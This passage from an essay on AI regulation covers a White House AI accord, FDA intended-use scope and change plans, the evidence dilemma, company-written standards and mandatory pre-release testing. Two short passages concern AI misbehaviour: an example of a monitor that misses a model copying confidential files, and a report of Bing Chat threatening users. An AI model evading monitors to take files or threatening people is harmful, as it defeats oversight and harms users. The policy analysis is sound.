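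Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines that the White House announced after officials met the companies. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have the board committee review their compliance. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have no minimum standards to audit against for the first month.

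The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch a model that tries to reach outside networks, but not one that copies confidential files. The auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended even while the model copies such files. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will develop the standards themselves.

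Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord could still be useful, because an auditor might discover problems that outsiders would otherwise never learn about, such as a monitor that was off for a month. But the accord doesn't oblige a company to publish what its auditor finds.

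### A medical device and its intended use

American medical-device law ties evidence to scope more closely than any of these instruments. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a device for an *intended use*, rather than declaring it safe in general, and the company's evidence has to cover that use. The riskiest devices need approval based on evidence of their own safety and effectiveness. Most moderate-risk devices need only *clearance*, for which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market with the same intended use. If no such device exists, a moderate-risk device can take a third route, called De Novo.

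IDx-DR, which took the De Novo route in 2018, is a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It was the first device the FDA authorised to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker ran a trial with 900 people at ten primary-care sites and could analyse the results of 819. The software detected 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild retinopathy (87%) and gave a correct negative result to 556 of the other 621 (90%). The company had set targets of 85% and 82.5% beforehand.

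The FDA's authorisation followed the trial closely:

| Part of the scope | What the FDA allowed | Connection to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Health-care providers, including those who don't specialise in eyes | The trial used ordinary clinic staff with a few hours of training |
| Patients | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, but not pregnant women | The trial enrolled people without a diagnosis; the disease can worsen quickly in pregnancy |
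| Task | Detecting more than mild diabetic retinopathy | The trial didn't test for other eye diseases |
| Equipment | One model of camera | All the trial's images for the software came from it |
| Result | "See an eye specialist" or "screen again in 12 months" | A second screening limits the harm of a missed case |

The software missed 25 of the 198 patients it should have found, and the true detection rate could have been as low as 82%. That failure rate would be terrible for an assistant that has to recognise heart attacks, but the FDA could accept it here because the scope kept the consequences of each failure small. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, and many people with diabetes don't get regular eye examinations.

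The system has two gaps. Doctors may legally use a device for purposes other than its intended use, because the FDA controls what companies sell and how they promote it but leaves medical decisions to doctors. Intended use also depends largely on a company's claims and design choices. An assistant that its developer advertises for checking symptoms would probably count as a medical device, while a general chatbot may not, even if people ask both about chest pain.

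Clearance also allows the baseline to fall over time, because each new device can be slightly worse than the last and still count as equivalent. The EU's code partly avoids this problem. It lets a company do less for a model at least as safe as a reference model, but only if the reference model went through the full assessment itself or was on the market before the code was published.

#### Updates approved in advance

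A company normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a burden for software that improves with new data. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a company describes future changes and how it will test them. If a change passes the agreed test, the company can make it without another submission.

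Suppose the maker of IDx-DR wants to support a second camera. An illustrative plan could contain:

| Part of the plan | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Description of the change | Accept images from the new camera, and retrain the software on such images if necessary |
| Protocol for making and testing it | Photograph 400 new patients, 100 of whom have the disease; release the update only if the software finds at least 85 of the 100 and gives at least 250 of the other 300 a correct negative result |
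| Assessment of its effects | Glare might hide damage to the retina, so the software rejects unclear images |

If the software finds 88 of the 100 patients and passes the other half of the test, the company can release the update. If it finds 80, the old version stays in use. Detecting another disease, such as glaucoma, would be a new intended use and need a new submission.

A plan like this can fail if it allows repeated attempts. A version that really detects only 80% of cases has about a 13% chance of finding at least 85 out of 100. If the company may retrain the software and try again with new patients, the chance that at least one of five equally bad versions passes that part of the test is about 50%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger test after each failure.

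The medical assistant's developer could use a similar plan for changes it can describe in advance. For instance, it could add Spanish once clinicians have reviewed 60,000 Spanish conversations and found no seriously harmful reply. But it can't predict how a new underlying model will behave differently, so a plan that covered replacing the model would have to require nearly all of the original testing again.

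### How much evidence a law needs

Legislators considering a new rule face the same problem as a developer with an inconclusive test. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on early evidence may prove useless or harmful, but governments that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when the harm comes.

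Many politicians and researchers lean towards waiting for evidence of a risk before regulating AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, and said that the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". It also quotes seventeen researchers who wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Waiting has merits, because a strict law against a danger that doesn't exist deprives people of useful products and can be hard to repeal.

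Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. For example, researchers can count a model's openly racist statements more easily than its subtler associations.

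A good record can also mislead people about a disaster that hasn't happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the tenth killed its crew. By the method used for the medical assistant, nine successful launches are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, so the record wasn't strong evidence of safety.

Casper and colleagues' most pointed argument is historical. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a scientist who made a similar case against climate action in 1990. Industries under threat have often asked for more research in order to delay rules. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the seventeen researchers had business ties that their article originally left out.

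The tobacco precedent doesn't quite fit. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing existing evidence, but the evidence for some of the worst AI risks is thin. The history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more proof, but it doesn't show how much proof is enough. The point about selective disclosure is stronger because it applies even if everyone is sincere. If companies hold the evidence and don't have to release it, regulators won't get it by waiting.

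Casper and colleagues therefore separate *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from rules about how they do it. They argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt the second kind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of the veto, reached a compatible conclusion, although Bommasani was also the first of the seventeen researchers. The report counts modelling, historical comparisons and adversarial tests as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened, and it favours disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

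Regulators should need more evidence for a rule that would do more harm if the danger turned out not to be real. Suppose that failing to act on a real danger does 50 units of harm, and that either a duty to report incidents or a ban would prevent it. If the reporting duty does 1 unit of harm when the danger isn't real, it is worthwhile once the chance of a real danger exceeds about 2%. If the ban does 50 units of harm when the danger isn't real, that chance has to exceed 50%. A reporting duty will usually prevent less harm than a ban, which raises the 2% threshold somewhat, but the gap between the two thresholds is still large.

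### When to demand an evaluation

Testing has costs too, so a regulator shouldn't demand every test that might reveal something. European courts consider a burden proportionate if it serves a legitimate aim, no lighter measure would serve that aim as well, and the burden isn't excessive compared with the benefit. A demand for an evaluation meets such a standard if some possible result would change what the developer or the regulator does, nobody can get the same information more cheaply, and the expected harm is large enough to justify the expense.

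The cost of testing for ordinary failures can grow in proportion to use. If each test conversation costs one cent, a developer that tolerates one harmful reply a year needs three test conversations, or three cents of testing, for every conversation with a patient. Most companies could afford that rate, which is the same for a service of any size.

The regulator should decide who has to run a laboratory study of biological risk by what the model can do, whatever the size of the company. An attacker needs only one account, so a dangerous model from a small company can do as much damage as one from a large company. This rule would be harder on small companies, because the study costs roughly the same for a company of any size. If it cost $2 million, it would add two cents to each of 100 million conversations but $100 to each of 20,000. The EU's code does let small companies report in less detail.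 If the developer of the medical assistant builds on another company's model, it could rely on that company's study, as long as it hasn't retrained the model or removed safeguards that the study depended on.

Regulators can't know what a model can do before anyone has tested it, so laws such as SB 53 use computing power thresholds as a rough guide. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want lawmakers to be able to adjust the number or replace computing power with another measure.

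### Companies that write their own standards

The EU's code, the California law and the White House accord all leave companies to write much of the standard others will judge them by. A practical reason is that the companies know their models best, and officials who fixed a detailed test in 2024 would be enforcing an obsolete one by now.

A vague standard is easier to meet than a precise one. Suppose one company promises to stop a release if novices with its model complete twice as many steps of a laboratory task as those without it, and another promises to stop if the help is "significant". If both release models that double the number of steps completed, the first has broken its promise, but the second can nearly always argue that it hasn't. A regulator that enforces only what each company wrote down will therefore be hardest on the companies with the most precise standards.

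The code partly addresses this by requiring frameworks and tests to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A company therefore can't choose the weakest test if its competitors use better ones. This works less well if all the companies stop improving together, or agree on a low standard at the regular meetings the accord provides for. Regulators could set a few minimum requirements themselves, such as having companies publish the number of trials and failures. They could also have people with no financial ties to the companies decide whether a threshold is clear enough to enforce.

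### Mandatory tests and waiting periods

By June 2026, Amodei thought that disclosure was no longer enough. Anthropic proposed that a qualified third party be required to test models above a threshold of computing power for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a release if these risks were unacceptable. Either a public agency would run the tests, as in aviation, or private organisations would run them under government inspection.

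In a survey described in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. Few such audits existed, so the survey is evidence of what experts expect. A law requiring them would have to specify who bears the burden of proof when a result is ambiguous.

The United States already has a voluntary waiting period. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, the government asked companies for access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Engadget reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted only 14. Thirty days may be enough to run automated tests and warn the owners of vulnerable software, but not to run a laboratory study with novices. If a stronger model normally replaces each one after six months,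 a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of that period and a 90-day wait half. It would make more sense to base the length of the wait on the test being run, and to end it early if the tester finishes early.

The review is hard for outsiders to check. Defense One (2026) reports that the order provides for a classified process to decide which models it covers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Engadget that an opaque procedure would let an administration use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the White House to publish the framework for these reviews. The government has good reason to keep test questions and attack details secret, but it could still publish its criteria and explain each decision.

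Critics of mandatory testing also worry about *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Large companies can afford tests that would ruin a small competitor, so it is reasonable to be wary when they ask for them. Requiring tests only above a threshold of computing power would exempt most small developers. Private testers are a more serious concern, because a tester that developers choose and pay may lose customers by being strict. The government could reduce this problem by assigning the testers and paying them from a common fee.

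The Trump administration's main objection to stricter regulation is foreign competition. UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks* says that Trump had rejected calls for it because it could weaken the country against China, and that his AI task force didn't discuss new laws at its first meeting in October. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports, though, that the group's charter proposes examining whether laboratories should have to report security breaches to the government.

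A country can apply the same tests to foreign companies that sell in its market, as the EU does, so testing needn't put its own companies at a disadvantage there. But it can't make a foreign developer wait before using a model in its own country, and it can do little about weights published abroad. A 30-day wait is therefore a minor setback for a country whose developers are six months ahead of foreign rivals, but a serious one if they are only six weeks ahead.
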